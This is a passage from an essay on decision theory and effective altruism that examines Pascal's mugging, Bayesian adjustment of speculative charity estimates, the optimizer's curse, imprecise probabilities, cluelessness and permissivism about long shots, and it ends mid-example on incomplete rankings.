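Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to think that either side has the greater total. But he also has no reason to think that the totals match to eighteen decimal places, and some philosophers would say that he shouldn't assign single probabilities at all.

Appealing to many muggers also works less well against a long shot that is supported by evidence. Searching for asteroids, for example, is more likely to prevent a collision than to cause one. Hiller and Hasan would assess such cases individually, though they think that at least some supposed risks to future people cancel out.

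### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more general reason for marking estimates down in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to people who multiply several rough guesses and, because the result is as likely to be too low as too high, treat it as the expected value of a donation. In one of his examples, a person could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. They guess wildly that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives, and if they take that guess literally, they should let the child drown.

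Karnofsky would instead treat the guess as evidence and combine it with a prior. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate does something similar, in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

A rough estimate of a charity's value doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses bell curves. Suppose the true values of comparable options follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, a measure of its spread. The estimate x is the true value plus an error, and the error follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation e. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a true value v, given the estimate, is proportional to

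exp(−(v − m)² ÷ 2s²) × exp(−(x − v)² ÷ 2e²)

The left-hand factor measures how common the value v is, and the right-hand factor how likely the estimate would be if v were correct. Their product is another bell curve, so its mean is the value of v at its peak, where (v − m)²/s² + (v − x)²/e² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The adjustment hardly changes a precise estimate but moves a very rough one close to the prior mean.

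Karnofsky measures value in standard deviations of the prior, with an average action at zero, so m is 0 and s is 1. He then supposes that someone estimates an action's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The formula becomes (1/X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²), which simplifies to X/(X² + 1).

| Estimate X | Value after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
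| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Once X passes 1, a higher estimate makes the action less attractive. By this reasoning, a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people should carry less weight than a threat to harm one. Karnofsky also thinks the result shows why shrinking an estimate by a large round percentage isn't enough. If someone estimates an action's value at a million and assumes a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless, they will still value the action at 100, whereas the formula gives a millionth.

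The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the GiveWell post, noted that marking down speculative estimates is consistent with maximising expected value, so the dispute is about how to calculate that value.

In a second post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky considers what would make a high estimate believable. Suppose K independent estimates all come out at X, each with an error of X. Their average has an error of X/√K, so the adjusted value is K × X ÷ (X² + K), which is highest when X = √K. The adjusted value can never exceed 0.5 with one such estimate, but it can reach 1 with four and 5 with a hundred. In practice, estimates for the same charity tend to share data and assumptions, so Karnofsky prefers to test a charity's claims from many angles, as an investigative journalist would.

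The adjusted value falls at high estimates only because the error grows in proportion to the estimate, X. Ord doubted that the error should grow that fast, and mentioned the square root of X as one alternative. The adjusted value would then be X/(X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky replied that with a proportional error, the chance that the true value is zero or less is the same for every estimate, and that this is reasonable for back-of-the-envelope calculations.

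### Why the best-looking estimate is usually too high

When people choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate also tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose that a donation would save ten lives at any of three charities. A donor estimates each charity's result separately, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 15. All three estimates are 5 only one time in eight, and the other seven times the highest is 15. The donor therefore expects to save 13.75 lives on average, but the donation saves ten.

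In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser describes Smith and Winkler's example, in which every option is worth nothing but the one that looks best appears to be worth something. Smith and Winkler call the difference between the result and the estimate "postdecision surprise".

The curse gets worse with more options and rougher estimates. Suppose there are 100 speculative projects that would each save ten lives, and each estimate has a 1% chance of being 1,000 and a 99% chance of being 0. These estimates are also right on average. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is 1,000, and a donor who funds that project will save ten lives instead of the 1,000 they expected.

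Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse is the same kind of adjustment that Karnofsky recommends. If every estimate is equally rough and every option has the same prior, the correction lowers the value of the best-looking option but leaves it in first place. The order can change when some estimates are much rougher than others. For example, suppose the prior has a mean of 5 lives and a standard deviation of 5. A well-studied charity with an estimate of 10 and a standard error of 1 is adjusted to 9.8, while a speculative one with an estimate of 20 and a standard error of 20 is adjusted to 5.9. Estimates for long shots tend to be rougher than estimates for safe bets, so the curse is a good reason to be suspicious of a long shot that looks better.

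### How low the prior has to be

Karnofsky's results for very high estimates depend on a prior that almost rules out such high values. On a bell curve, the probability density ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²² times the density at the mean. The researcher Carl Shulman objected, in a comment on the second GiveWell post, that real charities don't follow such a curve. A bell curve gives an option one chance in tens of thousands of landing more than four standard deviations above the mean, and one in hundreds of billions of landing more than seven above. Yet vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones.

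Shulman added that someone with this prior couldn't believe, even with hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or the Green Revolution had done far more good than ordinary charity, because they would always think a mistake or a hoax more likely. Yudkowsky's listener shows the same stubbornness when the silhouette appears.

Shulman also called one consequence of the prior the "Charity Doomsday Argument". For a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades, astronomers tracked 90% of the asteroids as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, work like that is immensely cost-effective. But the prior implies that almost certainly no charity is immensely cost-effective, and therefore that humanity almost certainly has no long future. He found it implausible that anyone could learn this from their intuitions about charity.

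Karnofsky agreed that the number of lives saved doesn't follow a bell curve. He had used one for simplicity, and he thought using one for the logarithm of that number was defensible. Ord thought even this gave too little probability to very large benefits, and pointed out that it can't represent projects that do harm.

Under less extreme priors, evidence can make a very unlikely benefit credible. Suppose that one project in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Everyday evidence often overcomes priors lower than one in a million. Someone who runs into a friend in a foreign city might have put the odds against it at billions to one beforehand, but still recognises the friend within seconds.

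In the running example, suppose the estimate of 29 million lives is either exactly right or completely worthless. The safe bet is then better only if the estimate has less than a 1 in 29 million chance of being right. Odds that low may be fair for a mugger's promise, but assigning them to a serious piece of research requires great confidence that it is wrong. Karnofsky has said that he meant the adjustment to target projects that rely on the size of the stakes and have no strong argument that they can help, not to rule out all work on extinction.

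The adjustment can also count the same doubts twice. Its formula assumes that the estimate doesn't already reflect the prior, but careful analysts often lower estimates that look too good to be true. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the raw evidence points to 10 with an error of 1. The formula gives 5. If the analyst reports 5 and a reader treats it as raw evidence with an error of 1, applying the formula again gives 2.5.

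### Why uncertainty lowers some estimates and raises others

Guesses about long shots range over many powers of ten, so bell curves on a logarithmic scale suit them better. Suppose the estimate is 10^7.5 lives, or about 32 million, which is close to the long shot's value when belief is spread evenly. Suppose also that the prior is centred on one life with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, and that the estimate has an error of e orders of magnitude.

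Karnofsky's formula now gives the middle of the final curve as a power of ten, but expected value uses the average number of lives, which is higher. For a bell curve on this scale, the average is the middle multiplied by 10^(1.15 × variance), where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10.

Let w = s²/(s² + e²), which is the weight on the estimate. The final curve has its middle at 10^(7.5w) and a variance of (1 − w) × s², so the power of ten of the expected value is

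w × 7.5 + (1 − w) × 1.15s²

The prior alone has an average of 10^(1.15s²) lives. The formula therefore moves the estimate towards that average, and moves it more when the estimate has a larger error. The table gives the expected number of lives after the adjustment.

| Error in the estimate | Prior spread of 1 order of magnitude | Prior spread of 2 orders | Prior spread of 3 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
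| 1 order of magnitude | 21,000 | 8.3 million | 61 million |
| 2 orders | 260 | 1.1 million | 240 million |
| 4 orders | 33 | 150,000 | 2.1 billion |
| No estimate, only the prior | 14 | 40,000 | 23 billion |

Karnofsky says that the rougher the estimate of a long shot's benefit, the less the long shot is worth. This is true if the prior has a spread of one or two orders of magnitude. If the spread is three, a rougher estimate makes the long shot worth more, because the prior's average is higher than the estimate. When the estimate has an error of four orders of magnitude, the long shot is worth 33 lives if the prior's spread is one order of magnitude and about two billion if it is three.

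Karnofsky finds that uncertainty lowers an estimate, while Tarsney, in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, finds that it raises one, because they mean different things by uncertainty. Karnofsky means error in the estimate, which makes it a poor guide to the truth, and Tarsney means the range of values that might be true. In Tarsney's example, someone has a best guess of how many people will ever live, but thinks a number ten times higher and a number ten times lower are equally likely. The average of those two numbers is about five times the best guess.

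Both kinds of uncertainty are usually present and should be treated differently. If an analyst could easily have made mistakes that changed the answer 10,000-fold, we should move the answer towards what we believed beforehand. But if a careful study finds that humanity's future could hold either a billion lives or ten trillion, we should average the two. The figure of 29 million in the running example comes from treating both ranges entirely as real spread, so it is too high if much of their width is error.

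Tarsney recognises that the highest estimates of the stakes often come from models that are too simple, such as one that assumes surviving this century secures a future of a billion years and leaves out all the later dangers. He replies that even a small chance that such a model is right is enough to make the expected value enormous. This is a good reply if the small chance reflects a real possibility, but Karnofsky would want to know what supports it.

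The same issue arises for guesses about very small probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, Russell (2022) imagines Pascal planning how to respond to future muggers. Half of them have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell which are which, so the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. Each mugger offers what looks to Pascal like a 50% profit on a wallet worth one happy day. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which have an expected value of 0.75 of a day at the average chance. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, with an expected value of about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest.

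Russell also tries bell curves, with a prior centred on 10⁻¹⁶, a spread of two orders of magnitude and an error of three. He calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, but he seems to have used the inverse of the final variance instead of the variance itself. With the variance, Pascal should multiply the estimate by about 2.6, because the prior's average is already 4 × 10⁻¹². He should still lower higher estimates, dividing one of 10⁻¹⁰ by about nine. Russell's main conclusion isn't affected, because any such correction is finite and a large enough promise can still outweigh it.

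### Where the prior comes from

Whether the long shot beats the safe bet can depend on the centre of the prior as well as its spread. The table assumes that a typical use of the money saves one life, the same as the safe bet. If the safe bet is instead unusually good, and a typical use saves a hundredth of a life, the result changes with the spread. With an error of four orders of magnitude in the estimate, the long shot is worth 0.44 lives if the prior has a spread of one order of magnitude, and about 3,800 if it has a spread of two. So a donor who is sure that charities don't differ much should choose the safe bet, while one who thinks they vary more widely should choose the long shot.

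People disagree about these figures even for ordinary health charities. David Barry, another commenter on the first GiveWell post, took $100 as the estimated cost of saving a life by treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, and assumed this was as good as the top 5% of charities working on the disease. If the cost-effectiveness of the middle 95% of those charities spans four orders of magnitude, a typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life. If it spans only one, a typical charity spends about $260. Barry thought different assumptions about this range were the main reason GiveWell and another organisation, Giving What We Can, recommended different charities.

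Karnofsky relies on intuition to choose the prior and doesn't offer a formula. For a charity that treats parasitic worms, the right comparison could be other deworming charities, all health charities or every use of money meant to help others, and nobody has the averages for any of these groups. He thinks his brain draws on far more experience than he could list and justify, but he admits that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

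Christian Smith, formerly the main analyst for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, objects to this in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He argues that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and then do the calculation. He thinks the process Karnofsky describes is sensible critical thinking but shouldn't be called Bayesian. He accepts that Smith and Winkler's method may work very well for an organisation with plenty of records of its projects' expected and actual results. But few charitable programmes have had their results measured rigorously, and many speculative causes are too new to have any results to measure.

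Smith illustrates the problem by guessing the odds that someone will develop whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer, in his lifetime. He starts with 1 in 10,000, changes his mind to 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A prior for a speculative project would have to rest on guesses like these, so the adjustment would use one invented number to correct another. Smith also rejects the method's assumption that people can always turn their uncertainty into precise probabilities. Coverage Critic recommends judging a project with several different models and favouring work with observable results.

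## The view that there are no precise numbers to multiply

Someone unsure of the odds can average over the possibilities, but must first decide how much weight to give each one. In the running example, spreading belief evenly over the logarithmic ranges makes the long shot worth 29 million lives. The figure rises to about 2.5 billion if belief is spread evenly over the ordinary ranges, so that the probability of success is as likely to lie above 0.00005 as below it. Both are natural ways of having no opinion, and the evidence favours neither.

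In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a simpler example. Someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. Giving equal weight to "red" and "not red" makes the probability of red a half, but giving equal weight to red, blue, green and so on makes it much lower.

Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, no single probability is right, and anyone who gives an exact figure is claiming knowledge that nobody has. In *Pascal’s Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva asks what precise probability you should give to snow in West Lafayette on New Year's Day 2080. Coverage Critic expects that atheists asked for the probability that an all-powerful god exists would give answers like 10%, 1% and 0.001%, and that someone who said 2% couldn't explain why it wasn't 4%.

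An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities used in place of a single number. Each probability in the set is admissible, meaning that the evidence doesn't rule it out, and the person assigns no weights to the probabilities. Each one gives an option an ordinary expected value, so the option has a range of expected values. The hard part is choosing between options by comparing their ranges.

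### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known example comes from Daniel Ellsberg (1961). An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball at random.

| The bet pays $100 if the ball is | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 to $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 to $100 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black supports both preferences, because the first makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if it is more likely.

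Someone with precise beliefs could consider black and yellow equally likely, since nothing distinguishes them, and be indifferent between the two bets in each pair. People who prefer the bets with known odds think this ignores the difference between knowing that a third of the balls are red and merely having no reason to expect more black balls than yellow. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) uses the urn to test rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities.

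### Three decision rules

Three rules come up most often:

- Worst-case rule: find each option's lowest expected value on any admissible probability, and choose the option for which this is highest.
- Maximality: rule out an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible probability.
- E-admissibility: permit an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one admissible probability.

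In the running example, the long shot's expected value ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹⁰ lives, and the safe bet's is 1 life. The worst-case rule selects the safe bet, because 1 is more than 10⁻⁶. Maximality gives no verdict, because each option is better on some admissible figures. E-admissibility permits both, because the safe bet is best on the lowest figures and the long shot is best on the highest.

Maximality and E-admissibility always permit the same choices when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose one vaccine saves ten people if a disease is strain 1, another saves ten if it is strain 2, and a third saves four in either case. If the probability of strain 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, the third vaccine never has the highest expected value, so E-admissibility forbids it. But neither of the others beats it at every probability, so maximality permits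 it as a hedge.

The worst-case rule explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because the bets with known odds have the better worst cases. Maximality permits those choices without requiring them. Mogensen considers this an advantage over E-admissibility, since no single probability assignment supports both choices.

A range of probabilities doesn't favour caution by itself. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, considers other rules for using the range, most of which would favour the long shot. One minimises the largest possible shortfall in expected value compared with the best available option. Choosing the long shot risks a shortfall of about one life, while choosing the safe bet risks one of ten billion. Another rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases, and favours the long shot unless the best case gets a weight below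 one in ten billion.

The worst-case rule is cautious because it treats the lowest estimate as correct. Mogensen doubts that rationality can require so much pessimism. He also notes that the rule can make people pay to avoid free information. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if a fair coin and a coin of completely unknown bias land the same way. The chance of this is exactly a half whatever the bias, so the ticket is worth 50 cents. Its holder may swap it for 40 cents at any time.

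Suppose she first sees the fair coin land heads. The ticket now pays only if the other coin also lands heads, and the chance of that could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the worst case the ticket is worth nothing, so she swaps it. She would do the same if the fair coin landed tails. Since she can foresee this, she would pay almost 10 cents not to see how the fair coin lands.

Maximality has the opposite fault, because it can rule out too few options. In one of Duncan's examples, lottery A has a chance between 0 and 2/3 of paying $3,000, and lottery B has a chance between 1/3 and 1 of paying $5,997. A's expected value is therefore between $0 and $2,000, and B's is between $1,999 and $5,997. Almost everyone would choose B. But if any chance for A can go with any chance for B, A is $1 better when its chance is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, so maximality doesn't rule A out.

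### Pascal's wager with a range of probabilities

Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, considers an agnostic whose probability for God's existence is a range that starts at zero. At every probability in the range above zero, wagering for God has infinite expected utility. At zero, the infinite reward adds nothing, so wagering is worth only what a religious life is worth in a world without God. If a secular life is better in that world, wagering is the better choice at every probability in the range except zero, so rationality doesn't require the agnostic to wager.

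If the range of probabilities excludes zero, all the rules Neiva examines favour wagering. So defenders of the wager argue that nobody should include zero. Duncan, who isn't a believer, calls including it dogmatic. Updating on evidence can't raise a probability of zero, so the bottom of the range would stay at zero however strong the evidence. Rinard (2018) also argues against including zero, at least if God's existence is a contingent matter. Hájek and Jackson reply that philosophers of religion commonly think God exists necessarily or not at all, which might allow a range that includes both zero and one.

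Duncan adds that someone whose range starts at zero would refuse to pay a penny for a ticket that pays $100 million if God exists. This is a good objection to the worst-case rule, which requires people to refuse, but maximality allows them to buy the ticket or leave it.

When the prize is finite, the range doesn't have to include zero to stop the long shot from winning at every probability in it. It only has to extend below the break-even probability, but that probability falls as the prize grows. Suppose Pascal thinks the chance that his mugger is honest lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². If the mugger promises 10²¹ happy days, the offer is worth at least ten days even at the lowest probability, so under all three rules Pascal should hand over a wallet worth one day. Imprecision therefore avoids fanaticism only if the range includes zero or its lower end falls at least as fast as the promises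 grow.

### Not knowing whether an act does good or harm

So far we have treated the safe bet as worth exactly one life. Greaves points out that even a trivial good deed has unforeseeable effects. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children's actions then have effects for millennia.

These effects don't fade away, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If each one is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. But for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so the unforeseen effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.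 Hiller and Hasan's many-muggers argument relies on the same kind of symmetry.

Hilary Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, but no clear way to weigh those reasons. Bed nets that protect children from malaria might raise the population, because more children survive, or lower it, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to think that they balance.

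Mogensen applies this to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that saving a young child's life with nets cost about $4,500. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would find this choice easy.

But even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could matter more than the child's life. Mogensen cites a conservative projection by Bostrom that implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If a donation that saves one child might also raise or lower the risk of extinction by up to one in 10¹⁵, its indirect effects are worth anywhere from −10 to +10 lives, and its total value lies between −9 and 11. If the effects of granting a wish are just as uncertain, giving to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected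 value on some admissible probabilities. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing good need not prefer the nets.

The worst-case rule does give an answer here, but the answer depends on the baseline. Buying the nets might lead to nine more deaths than not donating, so under the rule the donor should keep the money. But if donating is the baseline, the donor should give the money away, because keeping it might lead to 11 more deaths. To avoid this dependence, a donor would have to apply the rule to the value of the whole world's future, which is even harder to estimate. Maximality doesn't depend on a baseline, because it compares the options under each probability separately.

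Mogensen admits that he relies largely on intuition and can't prove our probabilities must be so spread out. Someone who thinks the effects of nets on extinction are as symmetrical as those of helping the old lady can keep the usual ranking. But it is hard to believe that the arguments about population balance to within one part in 10¹⁵.

Long shots have the same difficulty. If research meant to prevent extinction could also make extinction more likely, its expected value in the running example might range from −10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ lives. Better evidence about whether the research raises or lowers the risk of extinction would then be more useful than a better estimate of how many lives are at stake.

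Greaves is unsure how much this should trouble anyone. People choose degree courses, have children and give up caffeine without knowing whether the reasons for outweigh the reasons against, and few feel paralysed. If those decisions have the same structure as a donor's, donors may be making too much of their discomfort, or something else may be causing it.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

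Even a set of probabilities requires a list of outcomes. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so an ordinary expected value calculation leaves those futures out. He proposes a version that includes them, but thinks our judgments about unknown outcomes are too imprecise for us to compare strategies with it.

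Not knowing whether unknown benefits outweigh unknown harms isn't a reason to reply that they cancel exactly, as the effects of helping the old lady do. Discovering one overlooked consequence can also change what we should expect of the others. For instance, a donor who learned that a project had caused an unexpected political harm might reasonably suspect there were more.

DiGiovanni (2026) restates the argument in *Cluelessness* and says that it applies only to people trying to count all consequences for everyone, however distant, and leaves other values and moral norms in place. In *Announcing*, published the same day, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited essays in response and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique.

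The argument depends on imprecision as well as ignorance. Someone with precise beliefs can assign an overall expected value to the outcomes they haven't thought of, even if it is only a guess. DiGiovanni would say nothing justifies their particular guess. Whether that matters depends on what it takes to justify a precise probability, which is the main disagreement between him and defenders of precise probabilities.

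### What defenders of precise probabilities reply

One common reply is that people have to choose anyway. Coverage Critic quotes Nate Soares, who heads an AI research institute, as saying that people have to turn all their uncertainty into a probability to act. Greaves takes seriously the similar view that rational people settle on a precise probability by whatever means they can, and then follow expected value.

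People have to choose, but they can do so without a probability. They often pick arbitrarily between two equally good options, and maximality also lets them pick between options they can't rank. The reply shows that maximality offers little guidance in the hardest cases. But a donor who invents a probability to have something to multiply is also making an arbitrary choice when they pick that probability.

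A better reply is that precise probabilities can express the difference between knowledge and ignorance. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, attributes complex cluelessness to probabilities that new evidence could easily change. A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias might both have a 50% chance of landing heads. After each lands heads ten times in a row, the fair coin still has a 50% chance, while the other has a 92% chance if every bias was equally likely at the start. On this account, someone who feels clueless has a good reason to look for more evidence, but no reason to abandon expected value if they must choose now. This explains the discomfort well, but not why every bias should start out equally likely, and for long shots the answer can depend on the starting weights.

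Defenders of precision also object that the edges of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. A range from exactly 10⁻¹² to exactly 10⁻⁴ is as hard to justify as a probability of 10⁻⁸. Mogensen mentions that a range could have blurred edges, with some probabilities belonging to it only to a degree.

The objection matters little for maximality in the running example. The long shot's highest expected value could be a billion times lower and its lowest 100,000 times higher, and maximality would still not favor either option. The objection is more serious for the worst-case rule, which can rank two long shots solely by their lowest expected values. If one has an expected value between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹⁰ lives and another between 10⁻⁵ and 100, the rule favors the second only because 10⁻⁵ is larger than 10⁻⁶, and both of those numbers are made up.

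Another objection, from Adam Elga (2010), is that people whose probabilities are imprecise can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an event is between 20% and 80%, and knows she will be offered two bets, one after the other.

| Choice | The event happens | It doesn't happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept bet A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $10 |
| Accept bet B only | $15 | −$10 | −$5 to $10 |
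| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Decline both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Maximality and E-admissibility let her decline each bet, so she can miss a sure $5 without breaking either rule. A donor could make the same mistake by rejecting two projects that together would certainly do good, one of which does harm if the world is overpopulated and the other if it is underpopulated.

If she plans ahead, the worst-case rule leads her to accept both bets. Once she has accepted bet A, she will accept bet B too, because accepting it guarantees $5 while declining it leaves a worst case of −$5. If she declines A, she will also decline B and get nothing. She prefers $5 to nothing, so she accepts A.

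Someone who follows maximality can escape Elga's objection by applying the rule to whole plans. Declining both bets is worse than accepting both on every admissible probability, so the rule forbids declining both. If she has declined A, she must then accept B, even though she could have declined B if nobody had ever offered her A. That is slightly odd, but she has no preference against accepting B, so it is less demanding than asking a fanatic to keep a prize he would rather swap. Elga's objection therefore succeeds against maximality and E-admissibility when people apply them one choice at a time, but is much weaker when they apply them to plans.

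### Following one chain of reasoning or weighing many

Karnofsky also distrusts speculative figures, but he doesn't replace them with ranges. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) sets out his distinction between two ways of deciding. In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each step of a single argument and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, they look at the choice from several perspectives and limit each one's influence according to how well it would hold up if they knew more.

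His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccines twice. They cut the estimate for the space research by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. That leaves a quarter of the original estimate for the vaccines and 1/8,000 of the original estimate for the space research. The space research still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccines.

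A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as a weak point in favour of the space research. The quality of the organisations, expert opinion and past results are stronger points in favour of the vaccines, so the cluster thinker chooses the vaccines. A very uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an argument that it is ten times as promising.

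Karnofsky's main reason is that one wrong step can make the conclusion of a long argument badly wrong. Robin Hanson's case for having one's body frozen in the hope of later revival depends on ten conditions, and he gives each a probability of 50% to 80%. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 0.1% and 11% that all ten hold. If one of the probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the true chance is tens of thousands of times lower.

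Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, illustrates the idea with two chances to win $100. One depends on a fair coin, and the other on whether a little-known business goes public, which he also puts at 50%. Both have an expected value of $50, but an investor with a poor record should be more willing to take the coin flip, because the estimate for the business could easily be wrong.

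Karnofsky also warns against treating confusion as evidence. Someone might feel too unsure to say that a charity has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives, and then conclude that it saves 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. Karnofsky would pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but he wouldn't give $1 to a stranger who merely claimed to be able to save N lives.

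Cluster thinking can give an answer where maximality gives none, because several well-supported perspectives can outweigh a speculative one. It would probably favour the safe bet in the running example, and the nets over Make-A-Wish. But if long-term effects make up nearly all the difference between two charities, as Mogensen believes, knowing little about those effects doesn't make them less important. Karnofsky acknowledges that his approach can look strange, because it might give as much weight to one charity being better run as to the other's goal being 200 billion times as important.

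The decision can also depend on whether people count expert opinion, past results and conventional wisdom as one perspective or three, since they often overlap. Karnofsky accepts that a solid enough calculation should settle the matter under either approach. Supporters of a long shot can therefore change his mind by making their estimate less uncertain, but not by promising a larger benefit.

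## The view that reason permits several attitudes to long shots

Two people can agree on the odds of a long shot and on which outcomes are better, yet disagree about whether to take it. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney argues that both can be rational. He calls this position constrained permissivism.

On this view, a rational person may maximise expected utility with any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utility. One person's function might count every life in full up to a number too large to write down, so that in practice she follows expected value, while another's might flatten after a few thousand lives. A rational person may also leave some pairs of options unranked, and so have no settled policy on long shots.

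The position forbids only the extremes. It rules out fanaticism because of the money pump with the blue and green tickets. It also rules out the principle that some sure improvement always beats a small enough shift in probability, because that principle leads to circular preferences.

### Leaving options unranked

Someone who is indifferent between a long shot and saving 1,000 people for certain would choose the sure rescue if it saved one more person. But a person who has not ranked the two might still have no preference if the sure rescue saved 1,001 people, or 1,100.

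The usual objection is that such a person can end up with a worse result than one she turned down. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 people for certain now, or decline and then choose between saving 999 for certain and taking the long shot. She has not ranked the long shot against either rescue. She might decline to save the 1,000, since she doesn't prefer that to the long shot, and then save the 999, since she doesn't prefer the long shot to that either. Neither choice goes against her preferences, yet one more person dies than if she had taken the first offer.

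Tarsney answers that she should consider whole plans before she starts. Declining to save the 1,000 and then saving 999 is certain to be worse than saving the 1,000, so reason requires her to rule that plan out. She can do so by intending to save the 1,000, or by intending to take the long shot if she declines. Once she has declined, she must choose the long shot over the 999, so her first choice fills in part of her ranking.

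This looks like the resolve that Tarsney wouldn't allow the fanatic, who promises herself to keep whatever the double blue ticket yields. But the fanatic would have to act against her current preferences, whereas the donor only has to carry out a plan. Tarsney treats a preference for X over Y as an intention not to choose Y whenever X is available. The donor could still change her mind halfway and lose a life, but so could someone who had ranked every option. Tarsney conjectures, but has not proved, that ruling out dominated plans protects the donor from every trap of this kind.

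A similar rule for her plans as a whole limits how close she can come to fanaticism. She can follow expected value in choice after choice until an infinite gamble would make her overall plan dominated. With the blue and green tickets, there must be some prize that she doesn't firmly intend to swap, but nothing determines which prize it is.

A rational person can come closer to expected value than to the opposite extreme, the principle that puts sure improvements first. Whenever expected value ranks a finite list of options, some rational person could rank them in the same order. The sure-improvements principle gives cyclic preferences over some finite lists, and no rational ranking can match those.

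Tarsney has also argued, with Lederman and Spears, against gaps of another kind. Their *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) relies on two principles. The first is that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

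To see how these conflict with gaps in ranking, suppose that nobody can rank a life in music against a life in medicine, even if one of them comes with a small bonus, and that a coin toss decides Ann's and Ben's careers.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Different careers | Ann: music. Ben: medicine | Ann: medicine. Ben: music |
| Same career, with a bonus | Both: music and a bonus | Both: medicine and a bonus |

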